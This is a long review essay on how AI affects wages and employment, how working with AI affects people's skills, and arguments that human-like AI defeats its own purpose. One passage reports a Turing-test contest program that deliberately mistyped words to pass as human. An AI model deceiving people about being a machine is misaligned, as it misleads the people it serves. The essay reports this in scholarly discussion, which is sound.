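A worker's wage settles at or below the value of the computing that could do her most computationally demanding work. If matching an hour of that work takes three units of computing, and each unit would produce $2 of output elsewhere, she earns at most $6 an hour. The wage stays above zero because her work frees computing for other uses.

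Wages then stop rising while output continues to grow with computing. Suppose human workers together contribute as much as one unit of computing would. When machines also contribute one unit, labour receives at most half of all income. When machines contribute 99 units, labour receives at most 1%, even if nobody has taken a pay cut. As computing keeps growing, labour's share approaches zero and nearly all income goes to the owners of computing. Restrepo observes that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, whereas in this future "we would not be missed".

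He nevertheless concludes that workers as a group would earn at least as much as they did before AI. If some of them withdrew to a zone without AI, they could produce as they used to. If they produced more there than they added to the AI economy, moving them would raise total output. Competitive markets already maximise output, so no such gain is possible, and their combined wages in the AI economy must be at least as high. The argument covers only total wages, so wages in a particular profession could still fall. It also depends on the zone not having to compete with the AI economy for land, energy or other scarce resources.

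How wages change also depends on what delays automation. If a shortage of computing holds it back, wages adjust gradually. If the algorithms arrive late and computing is plentiful, firms automate each task as soon as they can. People whose tasks can't yet be automated then earn large premiums, like the ten trusted analysts, until their last task is automated and their pay drops suddenly.

### Reasons why people might still earn more

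Economists often answer fears of replacement with comparative advantage. David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them makes everything more cheaply, as long as each concentrates on the goods it gives up the least to produce. By analogy, people would always have something worth doing. Restrepo agrees, but he shows that this does not keep wages rising. If machines did half of the bottleneck work and people did the other half, the machines' half would grow with computing while the human half stayed fixed. Human work would then become more valuable until it was worth automating. In international trade, too, a large enough country ends up making both goods and setting their relative price. Comparative advantage can therefore guarantee people a job, but the wage might be only a few cents an hour.

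Scarce computing protects human work better, at least for a while. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out in *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, that annual improvement in microprocessor performance per dollar slowed from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013. They also cite an estimate that, in computer vision, employing people would remain cost-effective for decades even if automation costs halved every year. People may therefore keep doing some tasks that machines can do, because people are cheaper.

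Another of their examples is now out of date. To show how much computing some abilities might need, they used ARC-AGI-2, a test of applying unfamiliar rules, on which the best AI scored 16% and people averaged 62%. The leading systems have since passed that human average. Chip prices may still limit automation, but it is risky to assume that any particular skill will remain beyond AI.

Customers' preference for human-made services is a different kind of limit, and Restrepo doubts that it is a firm one. He imagines an AI that works as well as the best therapists, knows the patient perfectly and never gets tired, and asks whether anyone would still insist on a human. He asks the same about parents with a sick child. These examples are persuasive because patients mainly want to get better. The argument is weaker when the person doing the work is part of what the customer is paying for. Thompson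 and colleagues give the example of athletes, whose struggle and achievement are much of the point of sport.

If no amount of computing can substitute for a human runner, Restrepo's ceiling on pay does not apply to her, and her pay could rise for as long as richer audiences kept wanting more. Thompson and colleagues think the economy could still grow without limit as long as machines did enough of the other work. Some people could therefore earn good incomes from services performed by humans even after machines had replaced most workers, but it is unclear how many.

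Thompson and colleagues also question whether workers would gain overall. They note that Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, while today's economy is already partly automated. They also note that wages have tended to fall when machines took over workers' most expert tasks. The owners of AI, they add, might gain enough political power to change how income is distributed, so that workers no longer received what they contributed. This concern is part of the wider problem of gradual disempowerment.

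The remaining reason concerns timing. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that how quickly people and organisations change will determine how quickly AI has effects. In their example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but new drugs still have to go through years of clinical trials. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that agents produced. Narayanan and Kapoor had already classed AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

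This is a good reason to expect replacement to take longer than AI's capabilities alone would suggest. It doesn't contradict Restrepo, whose main results concern the long run. Kapoor and colleagues themselves treat bottlenecks as open to reform and ask how drug testing could be made faster.

### Employment in 2025 and 2026

So far, AI has not caused mass unemployment. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Yale Budget Lab found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in US employment, and that an International Labour Organization review concluded that large-scale displacement remained limited. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the Yale group still found no clear link in October.

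The clearest signs of replacement are among young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States, and found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The paper's August 2026 revision covers millions of workers up to June 2026. By then, employment among these young workers was 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as employment among people their age in less exposed jobs. The researchers found nothing similar for experienced workers.

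Employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to substitute for human tasks, and it held steady or rose where AI mostly complements workers. In the $6 example, pay could fall or hiring could stop. These employers have mostly hired fewer young people, and base pay has barely changed. Few of the people affected were dismissed, so layoff figures would not show most of the change.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their findings as early, descriptive indicators and do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they control for education, part of it began before generative AI, and it is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. But it persists when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and when they allow for interest rates and remote work.

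Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for a similar effect in US survey data for June, July and August 2026 and found none. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but were not officially unemployed made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate did not rise significantly either. This result and the earlier one could both be correct, because a graduate who fails to get a programming job and becomes a shop manager widens the gap in exposed occupations without adding to unemployment. So far, AI may have kept young people out of particular jobs more than it has left them unemployed.

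Call centres are a good test because language models are good at conversation. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts worldwide headcount 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The latest eight of 70 quarterly readings since 2009 are the only ones to show a fall from the year before, and the most recent fall is the steepest. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to track other office and administrative work. After ChatGPT appeared, it stalled or declined while other white-collar work kept growing, so a general slowdown is an unlikely explanation.

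Call-centre workers who leave tend not to move up. Among those in these countries who changed jobs, only 10.8% went into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay rose by 7% to 13%. Half moved to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

The Philippines seems to be an exception. Its contact-centre and business-process companies added about 60,000 workers in 2025, for a total of 1.68 million, according to industry figures in The Straits Times. The economist Torsten Slok, quoted in Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, thinks AI is fuelling the industry's expansion. The Straits Times cites a study in which AI assistance raised the number of customer issues resolved per hour by 15%, with the largest gains for less experienced workers. At that rate 100 people can do the work of 115,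 so employment grows only if the volume of work rises by more than 15%. Slok could be right, because lower costs might attract that much extra business.

The two sets of figures also measure different things. The Philippine total includes business-process work as well as call centres and stops at the end of 2025, while the Revelio Labs figures cover the world and run into 2026. The decline began in high-income countries, and the Philippines could gain from work that moves there even as the global total shrinks. The economist JC Punongbayan points out in The Straits Times that rising totals don't rule out replacement either, since companies can cut some positions while adding others and might have hired more without AI. The industry has lowered its best-case employment target for 2028 from 2.5 million to 2.14 million. Punongbayan sees this partly as a correction of ambitious expectations and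 notes that American proposals to discourage offshoring could also hold back hiring.

He worries more about new recruits, like the young Americans in the payroll data. If AI takes over the simple calls that beginners learn from, call centres could run short of experienced staff, as the translation profession might. He recommends paid apprenticeships and supervised progression into harder work.

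## What happens to people's own skills when they use AI

Some people fear that beginners in call centres and translation agencies will lose the easy work they used to learn from. Many beginners who do find jobs now use AI at work, as do their experienced colleagues. They may do better work with its help without becoming more skilled.

Researchers measure how AI affects what a person can do in three ways. For performance with the tool, they compare people who use AI with people who don't. For combined performance, they compare a person and an AI working together with whichever of them does better alone. For unaided ability, they test what the person can do without the tool after having used it.

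Better performance with an AI can hide a loss of unaided skill. Suppose a trainee auditor finds five of ten errors in a set of accounts by herself and nine with an AI. After a year she still finds nine with the AI, but only three alone. Her employer's records of her work with the AI show no change, and only a test without it can detect the loss. The loss matters when the AI is unavailable, and also when it is wrong, because someone who can find only three errors herself is less likely to notice the one it missed. Hernández-Orallo and Vold allowed for such losses in their account of extension.

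### When the pair does worse than the machine

Most experiments have measured how well people perform while using AI, and most have found a gain. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that tested people alone, the AI alone and the two together. To compare tasks scored in different ways, they used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

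On average, people with AI outperformed people without it by 0.64 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people working alone. But human-AI pairs did 0.23 standard deviations worse, on average, than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. The pair beat people working alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks, each with an AI that was 73% accurate. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. They classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either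 alone.

In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. That would explain the results for the birds and the hotel reviews, although their analysis did not test it directly. They also left out tasks that neither a person nor an AI could do alone, where working together might help most.

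Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the papers and extract the numbers. By October 2026 it covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53, but fell short of the better of the two, person or AI, by 0.35. That shortfall is larger than the 2024 one, but the margins of error overlap too much for this to be good evidence of a decline. Newer models seem to have changed the overall pattern very little.

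In the update, pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, an arrangement that only three of the earlier experiments had planned in advance. Gains over people working alone were also larger when the AI gave explanations, which had made no significant difference in 2024. These are correlations across very different experiments, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. The analysis covers only peer-reviewed work, so many of the models in it are probably weaker than those people were using by late 2026.

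Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone. An employer can learn from the rest that staff do better with AI, but not whether the staff add anything to what the AI can do by itself.

### Overruling a machine that is usually right

People may soon add little to medical diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) accompanied a paper in *Science* on MAI-DxO, a system in which several simulated doctors propose diagnoses, choose tests and debate the results. A Korean news report, 박 (2026), *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, gives the scores. On 304 very difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83% of the time. General physicians were right 22% of the time from memory and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

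Specialists or teams would normally handle cases as hard as the journal's, so generalists are a weak comparison. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the test was a simulation and did not show what would happen to patients. Microsoft is working with a Boston hospital on a study of real patients.

The scores compare doctors with the system, not with doctors who use it. But simple arithmetic shows how little room they leave for a doctor to improve on its answers. Suppose the machine is right in a share *m* of cases. A doctor reviews its answers, corrects a share *f* of its mistakes and wrongly overturns a share *s* of its correct diagnoses. Together they are right in a share

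*m + f(1 − m) − sm*

of cases. The doctor improves on the machine only if *f(1 − m)* is larger than *sm*.

Suppose she corrects 36% of the machine's mistakes, the same as her success rate on the journal's cases. This assumption is generous, since the cases the machine gets wrong are probably harder than average. If the machine is right half the time, she can wrongly overturn up to 36% of its correct answers before she does more harm than good. That limit falls to about 7% if the machine is right 83% of the time, and to less than 2% if it is right 95% of the time.

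A doctor who is right 36% of the time by herself would at first disagree with many of the machine's correct answers. To improve on the machine's score of 83%, she would have to defer to it in nearly all of those cases but keep her own answer in the few where it was wrong. If she always deferred, the pair would only match the machine, and she would add nothing to the diagnosis. She can contribute by doing a different part of the job, such as examining the patient or noticing that the history is incomplete, which fits the finding that pairs do better when they divide the work.

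### Practising with the answers at hand

A weaker partner could still benefit if working with the machine taught her something. To find out, researchers have to take the machine away.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of mathematics teaching at a large Turkish high school. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial ran in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms, over four 90-minute sessions. Some students practised with an ordinary ChatGPT-style chatbot, others with a version that gave hints without revealing the answer, and a third group without AI. They all then took a test on the topic without help.

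KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students using an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than students without AI, and those using a tutoring version solved 127% more. On the test, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while students who had used the tutoring version scored about the same as those without AI.

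A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have overestimated both chatbots. The ordinary one left students worse at mathematics than if they had never used it, probably because it did the thinking that the practice was meant to make them do. Hints seem to have prevented that harm, but the tutor that gave them more than doubled practice scores without producing a measurable gain in learning. Hamsa Bastani told Knowledge at Wharton she worried that people who use AI as a "crutch" would never build the skills they need to use it well.

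The trial covered one subject at one school for a few hours, with a model that is now several generations old. Better models make fewer mathematical mistakes, which could help students who follow the reasoning. They also make copying the answer safer, so it is hard to say whether the result would be better or worse today.

Adults learning at work can have the same problem. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), ran randomised experiments with software developers who had to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those who could use AI understood the concepts less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and were not significantly faster on average. Developers who handed over the whole task saved some time but learned less, while some who used AI in ways that kept them thinking learned well. But the developers chose how to use AI, so this difference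 may reflect how keen they were to learn.

Both experiments are about people who fail to gain a skill. The best evidence on whether people lose a skill they already have comes from colonoscopy.

### Colonoscopists before and after AI

Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, by passing a camera through the bowel. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which she finds at least one. A higher rate is associated with better cancer prevention. AI systems can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves.

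*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. The system came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of almost 28 years' experience. Their unaided adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

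The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before they had any AI. In the later months, they found them in 22.4% of patients without AI and 25.3% with it, so a comparison limited to those months would suggest that the AI helped. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that published trials may have overstated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already got worse. In the commentary *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, the Stanford gastroenterologist Zhou (2025) replies that nobody can tell without checking whether the doctors in those trials had used AI before.

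There are other possible explanations for the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the earlier period to 1,382 in the later one, so the doctors may have been more rushed. The study didn't record how long they spent inspecting the bowel, which Zhou considers an important gap. Patients in the later period were also slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

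Even if AI did cause the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. Doctors with decades of experience probably did not forget in three months how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. That would still be bad for patients, but doctors could recover from it much faster than from a real loss of skill.

A larger study found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, which doesn't require a laboratory to confirm what the polyp is. The detection rates therefore can't be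 compared with those in the Polish study.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 experienced doctors (Budzyń and colleagues) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| 6 experienced doctors (Pedersen and colleagues) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced doctors (Pedersen and colleagues) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. They seemed to keep part of that gain after AI was removed, but the remaining gain almost disappears when the researchers adjust for which doctors did the examinations. The experienced doctors neither gained nor lost much. Their odds of finding a polyp after using AI were between 24% lower and 12% higher than before. This range includes a small loss, but not one as large as the 31% that Budzyń and colleagues estimated for adenomas.

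Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were switching between days with AI and days without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues think the decline may fade after doctors stop using AI. If so, it would mainly affect people who use AI most of the time and occasionally have to manage without it, as many workers do. The Norwegian study also has weaknesses. It lasted more than three years, long enough for beginners to improve for other reasons, and three of its seven doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

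*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, cites the Polish result as the only direct evidence of deskilling its search found. AI may make experienced doctors less attentive when they work without it, but nobody has yet shown that it permanently reduces their skill.

### Why Go players improved

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, defeated the former world champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Players soon had access to programs stronger than any human. If a superior machine always weakened people's own abilities, professional Go players should have become less skilled.

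Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) found the opposite in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*. They analysed 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of each game. They used a superhuman program to estimate the player's chance of winning after each move, and compared it with the chance after the program's preferred move. If the program's move gave a 55% chance and the player's gave 52%, the player lost three points and scored 97 out of 100.

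The quality of human play in Go had barely changed in 66 years, but it rose sharply after 2016. Players also began to leave known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before strong Go programs appeared, the first move to depart from a known sequence scored about 0.6 points lower than other moves. Afterwards the difference was less than 0.1, because these novel moves had improved by about 1.1 points and the others by 0.6.

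Memorising the machine's moves may explain some of the players' improvement, but they must also have understood something about why those moves worked. Shin and colleagues found that quality rose even among the 60% of moves that differed from the program's choice. It also rose after move 20, when almost every game has reached a position that has never occurred before, and in replies to opponents who had just departed from the program's line, where a memorised sequence would be no use.

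The study had no comparison group of professionals without access to the programs, so it cannot prove that AI caused the change. Still, it is hard to explain otherwise why a sudden rise followed six flat decades just as the programs arrived.

Several things probably account for the difference between these players and the students in Turkey. Professionals compete without the program, so it is useful to them only if it improves their own play. Lee said that AlphaGo "made me realize that I must study Go more." The students could finish the practice problems with the chatbot's answers, even though a test was coming. The professionals also knew the game well enough to ask why a strange move was good, and they had years to work it out, while the students had only four sessions on new topics. No experiment has tested these causes separately, but together they suggest that AI helps people learn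 when they have to do the task themselves afterwards and know enough to question what it shows them.

The machine's strength therefore has opposite effects on two of the measures. A person can add little when deciding together with a much stronger machine, but she can learn more from a stronger machine by studying its decisions and then making her own. The doctors in Microsoft's comparison might learn a lot from MAI-DxO even if they could rarely correct it, provided they had to commit to a diagnosis before seeing its answer.

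### A generation that has always had AI

The studies of learning and deskilling measure effects on individuals over weeks, months or a few years, and nearly everyone in them learned the basics without AI. The Polish doctors had practised for decades before it arrived, most of the Go professionals had trained on human games, and the Turkish students had been at school for years before ChatGPT existed. None of these studies can show what happens to people who have used AI since they first learned to read or count.

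The closest evidence comes from a small study and is, if anything, encouraging. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that endoscopists who had trained with AI from the start did better in their later independent work than those who had trained conventionally. But the study was retrospective and included only six endoscopists, so ordinary differences in talent could account for the result. The trainees' teachers had also presumably learned without AI themselves, and could show them what to look for when the AI marked nothing.

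A trial that lasts one term cannot detect changes in skill that build up over generations. If people who had always relied on AI were slightly less able to work alone, they would be weaker teachers, and the loss could build up even though no single generation lost much. Gains could also build up if young people learned from machines, as Go players have.

In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) points out that records of how people use AI show them using expertise they already have, but not whether they are gaining more. Controlled experiments measure what people can do without AI, but only in narrow groups and settings. Fan argues that current measurements therefore cannot show whether AI is eroding skills across society. She proposes linking people's usage records, with their consent, to independent tests of their ability, while varying whether the AI gives them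 answers, hints, feedback or an evaluation.

Such a study would also need a comparison group of children who are growing up without AI. Researchers can still find adults who learned without it, but adults differ from children in too many other ways to make a good comparison. In countries where most pupils have a chatbot on their phone, children growing up without AI will be hard to find and probably unusual in other respects.

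## Whether human-like AI defeats the purpose of building AI

If a chatbot answers a student's practice problems and leaves her worse at mathematics, it has done what she asked but defeated the purpose of the practice. Some critics make the same complaint about AI as a whole, arguing that the closer it comes to matching or resembling people, the worse it serves the purposes that made it worth building.

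Three separate arguments for the view that human-like AI defeats the purpose of building AI concern machines that copy human abilities, machines with minds like ours, and machines that produce results without the human understanding that used to come with them.

### Copying what people can already do

The argument against copying human abilities runs as follows:

1. People build AI to gain abilities and living standards that they could not have without it.
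2. Machines contribute most to this when they do things people cannot do and when the work still needs people.
3. Developers who set out to copy human abilities mostly get machines that do what people can already do, and that therefore replace them.
4. So making AI human-like works against the purpose of building it.

In *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, Hayes and Ford (1995) urged AI researchers, on engineering grounds, to give up Turing's imitation game as a goal, partly because it was a bad experiment. A machine wins when the judge finds no difference between it and a person, but that may only mean the judge asked poor questions. The game also can't measure partial progress, since a player who slips up a tenth of the time will nearly always lose. It also rewards deceit. The winner of the Loebner competition, a contest based on the game, sometimes mistyped a word on purpose and then corrected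 it at human typing speed. Some judges took a woman for a machine because she wrote long, informative paragraphs.

Hayes and Ford objected to human-like AI mainly on practical grounds, arguing that the world already has plenty of human minds, so a machine that duplicated one would add little. They compared AI to flight. Inventors copied birds for centuries, and the US patent office granted a patent for a feather-covered flying suit as late as about 1900. The Wright brothers instead treated lift, stability, control and the ratio of power to weight as separate problems and solved them one at a time. Aircraft now fly at three times the speed of sound, although they cannot land on a branch as birds do. Hayes and Ford wanted machines that would amplify human thinking as hydraulic power amplifies muscle, and they were happy for each machine to do only one thing well, such as mowing lawns or preparing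 tax returns.

Hayes and Ford's goal has held up better than their engineering advice. Imitating people has been a good way to train machines. Language models learn largely by predicting text that people wrote, and they have become far more general tools than the specialised programs Hayes and Ford admired. But passing for a person has turned out to be worth very little in itself. When AI did pass the Turing test, daily life hardly changed, as OpenAI remarked.

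In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) made the economic case against human-like AI. He calls AI "human-like" if it reproduces what people can do, however it works internally, so developers can't avoid his objection by following Hayes and Ford's advice to stop imitating people.

Brynjolfsson thinks copying human abilities creates less wealth than adding new ones. He imagines that Daedalus, the inventor of Greek myth, had automated all the work of his time: herding sheep, making pots, weaving tunics, repairing carts and bleeding the sick. The Greeks would have lived in leisure, but their health and living standards would have been far below ours, because even free pots and carts have limited value. Most of the value economies have created since then has come from new goods and services. Brynjolfsson cites an estimate that 60% of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

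Brynjolfsson also thinks that substitutes for human labour weaken the people they replace. Workers can insist on a share of what they produce while production depends on them. Much of this power comes from knowledge in their heads, which no employer can own or transfer. Once a machine has that knowledge, its owner can copy it and concentrate it in a few hands. A government could still share out the gains, but the people receiving them would have little power to object if those in control changed their minds. He calls this the "Turing Trap", a stable situation in which people without power cannot improve their position. He compares it to free trade. Economists had proposed that the winners compensate the losers, but the winners became more powerful and went back on the bargain.

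The trap is hard to avoid because automation suits several groups. Researchers like to copy a human ability because they already know the task is possible. Managers can replace a worker with a machine without reorganising the firm, and wages are usually their largest cost. Tax law favours automation too. In 2021 the top US federal rate was 37% on wages but 20% on long-term capital gains. Brynjolfsson wanted governments to correct such incentives rather than slow the technology down.

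The best reply is that the most useful help may require general ability. Brynjolfsson concedes that specialised technology fails when something unexpected happens and that human-like intelligence copes better. An assistant has to understand a biologist's experiment to spot the flaw in it, and an assistant that understands it well enough could probably design the next experiment. It may therefore be impossible to build AI that gives people this kind of help without building AI that could also replace them.

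The reply also weakens the Daedalus example, which depends on his machines never inventing anything. Human-level machines could also do much of an inventor's work, so Greeks who owned them might eventually have had modern medicine. It is therefore doubtful that human-level AI would create less wealth than tools built to assist people. But Brynjolfsson's worry about bargaining power gets stronger, because people would no longer be needed for the new work either.

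Another reply is that some researchers build human-like AI to study minds. *The Turing Test Is Not A Trick* (Harnad, 1992) defended Turing's standard as a scientific criterion. Harnad argued that a theory of how the mind works should enable someone to build a machine that can do everything people can do, and that fooling a judge proves nothing. Hayes and Ford disagreed even about this, because they expected the science of thinking to advance through machines quite unlike us. They compared it to the discovery of the airfoil, the wing shape that produces lift. Engineers discovered it by experimenting with artificial flyers, and only then could anyone recognise it in a gull's wing. Harnad's standard is a demanding test of a theory, but a machine that meets it explains little if its makers don't know how it works, which is largely the case with language models.

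### Testing people and machines together

If the danger is that developers aim to replace people, one remedy is to change their aim. Most benchmarks, the standard tests by which developers compare models, give the AI a task to do alone. In *AI Should Not Be an Imitation Game* (2025), Andreas Haupt and Brynjolfsson called instead for "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI solve the task together. The name comes from chess, where a centaur is a human player working with a program. According to *UpBench* (2025), which describes an agent benchmark based on real jobs, such tests can measure how much an AI adds to what people can do and how well people can work with it.

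Testing people and AI together costs more than testing AI alone because it requires recruiting participants, and the scores depend on who takes part. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) acknowledges these difficulties but argues that researchers can overcome them and that the need for AI that works with people outweighs them.

A bigger problem is that a developer could raise the joint score of a person and an AI by improving the AI until the person is nearly unnecessary. Suppose a model scores 70 on a set of legal problems alone and 80 with a lawyer, and the next version scores 90 alone and 91 with her. The joint score has risen by 11 points, but the lawyer's contribution has fallen from 10 points to 1.

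Testing the AI alone as well would reveal the change. But if developers were rewarded for the size of the lawyer's contribution, they could increase it by making the AI worse on its own. Joint tests are still useful because they show whether people are contributing anything, though they can't ensure that people will keep contributing.

### Owning a mind like ours

A machine might be useful enough to satisfy Brynjolfsson and still be something that nobody should own. This argument concerns the machine's inner life:

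1. People build AI to have something they can own, copy, retrain and switch off whenever it suits them.
2. A machine with a mind enough like ours would have moral status, which means that people would owe it consideration for its own sake.
3. Nobody may treat a being with that status in these ways merely because it is convenient.
4. So a developer who succeeded in building such a mind could not rightly use it as intended.

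The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza defended the second premise in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015). They argued that if one being deserves more consideration than another, some relevant difference must explain why. Neither being made of silicon nor having a designer is a relevant difference. Some possible AI would differ from us in no relevant way, so it would deserve similar consideration. They added that its makers might owe it more than they owe human strangers because, like parents, they would be responsible for its existence and much of its character.

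Others accept that such a mind would have claims on us and conclude that nobody should build one. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010) that robots should be servants, not persons. By "slaves" she meant servants that people own, and she insisted that having them is good only if it dehumanises no one. People set a robot's goals, directly or through its design. She thought that calling a robot a person lets its makers and owners escape responsibility and diverts care from people.

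The philosopher Daniel Dennett reached a similar conclusion in an essay for the collection *Possible Minds* (2019). He argued that the world has enough conscious agents and that "we need intelligent tools". He also worried about accountability, because a person who breaks a promise can suffer for it, while an artificial agent that its owner can restore from a backup has much less to fear. People could have duties to such an agent but little means of enforcing its duties to them.

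The simplest reply is that human-level ability may not bring moral status. A human-level machine might feel nothing, and then its owner would not wrong it by switching it off. The argument would then apply only to machines with the relevant kind of inner life, and developers could try not to build those. But nobody knows which features produce an inner life, so developers can't tell what to leave out. Schwitzgebel and Garza therefore advise developers to be cautious about building systems whose moral status would be in serious doubt.

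Another reply is to design a machine that wants to serve. The philosopher Steve Petersen argued in *The Ethics of Robot Servitude* (2007) that a robot built to enjoy doing laundry would not be wronged by a life of laundry. Schwitzgebel and Garza disagreed in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020). In one of their examples, engineers build a conscious space probe whose greatest wish is to die on a scientific mission into the sun. The probe goes gladly, but its makers chose that wish for their own benefit. Schwitzgebel and Garza concluded that an AI with the moral status of a human being should have self-respect and the freedom to explore values other than those its makers gave it. Petersen's view is plausible for laundry but much less so for the probe. An owner who follows Schwitzgebel and Garza's advice, though, can't be sure the machine will keep wanting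 to do the work.

People also use one another's labour without wronging anyone, so a machine with rights could presumably take a job and keep some of its usefulness. But for a firm that had to pay its AI, let it resign and keep it in existence, the AI would be much like another employee, and the firm would lose the savings that come from copying a worker a thousand times and deleting the copies when the work is done.

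This doesn't trouble people who want to create new persons, as parents do, because a being with claims of its own is what they want to make. The philosopher Derek Shiller goes further and argues for letting artificial beings replace humanity.

### Suleyman's objection and Anthropic's rule

A different problem arises if a machine only seems to have an inner life, because people may make sacrifices for something that cannot be wronged. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, warned of this in *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* (2025). He saw no evidence that existing AI was conscious, but he thought that within two or three years developers could build AI that convincingly seemed conscious by combining fluent speech, a long memory, an empathetic personality and claims to have experiences. He feared that many people would then campaign for its rights and even its citizenship.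 He wanted developers to leave out the signs of consciousness and make AI that always presents itself as AI.

Together with the argument about ownership, this gives the builders of human-like minds a dilemma. If the mind is real, they are not entitled to use it freely, and if it is only apparent, its likeness to a person misleads the people it was supposed to help. Suleyman's remedy addresses the second problem, but a machine trained never to mention feelings would give the same answers whether or not it had any. Its makers would therefore lose a possible, though unreliable, source of evidence about whether the mind is real.

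Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, already limits what paying customers may do to them, though it has described itself as highly uncertain whether they have moral status. Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026) reports that on 8 October 2026 the company announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards the models. The ban, which took effect on 12 November, covers only extreme cases and exempts ordinary frustration, dark themes in fiction, and research.

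The rule does not interfere much with using the models as tools. Laws against cruelty to horses and dogs similarly allow people to own them and put them to work. A modest degree of moral status would therefore restrict how people use AI without defeating the purpose of having it. The argument that human-like AI defeats that purpose holds only if the machine's moral claims are close to a human's.

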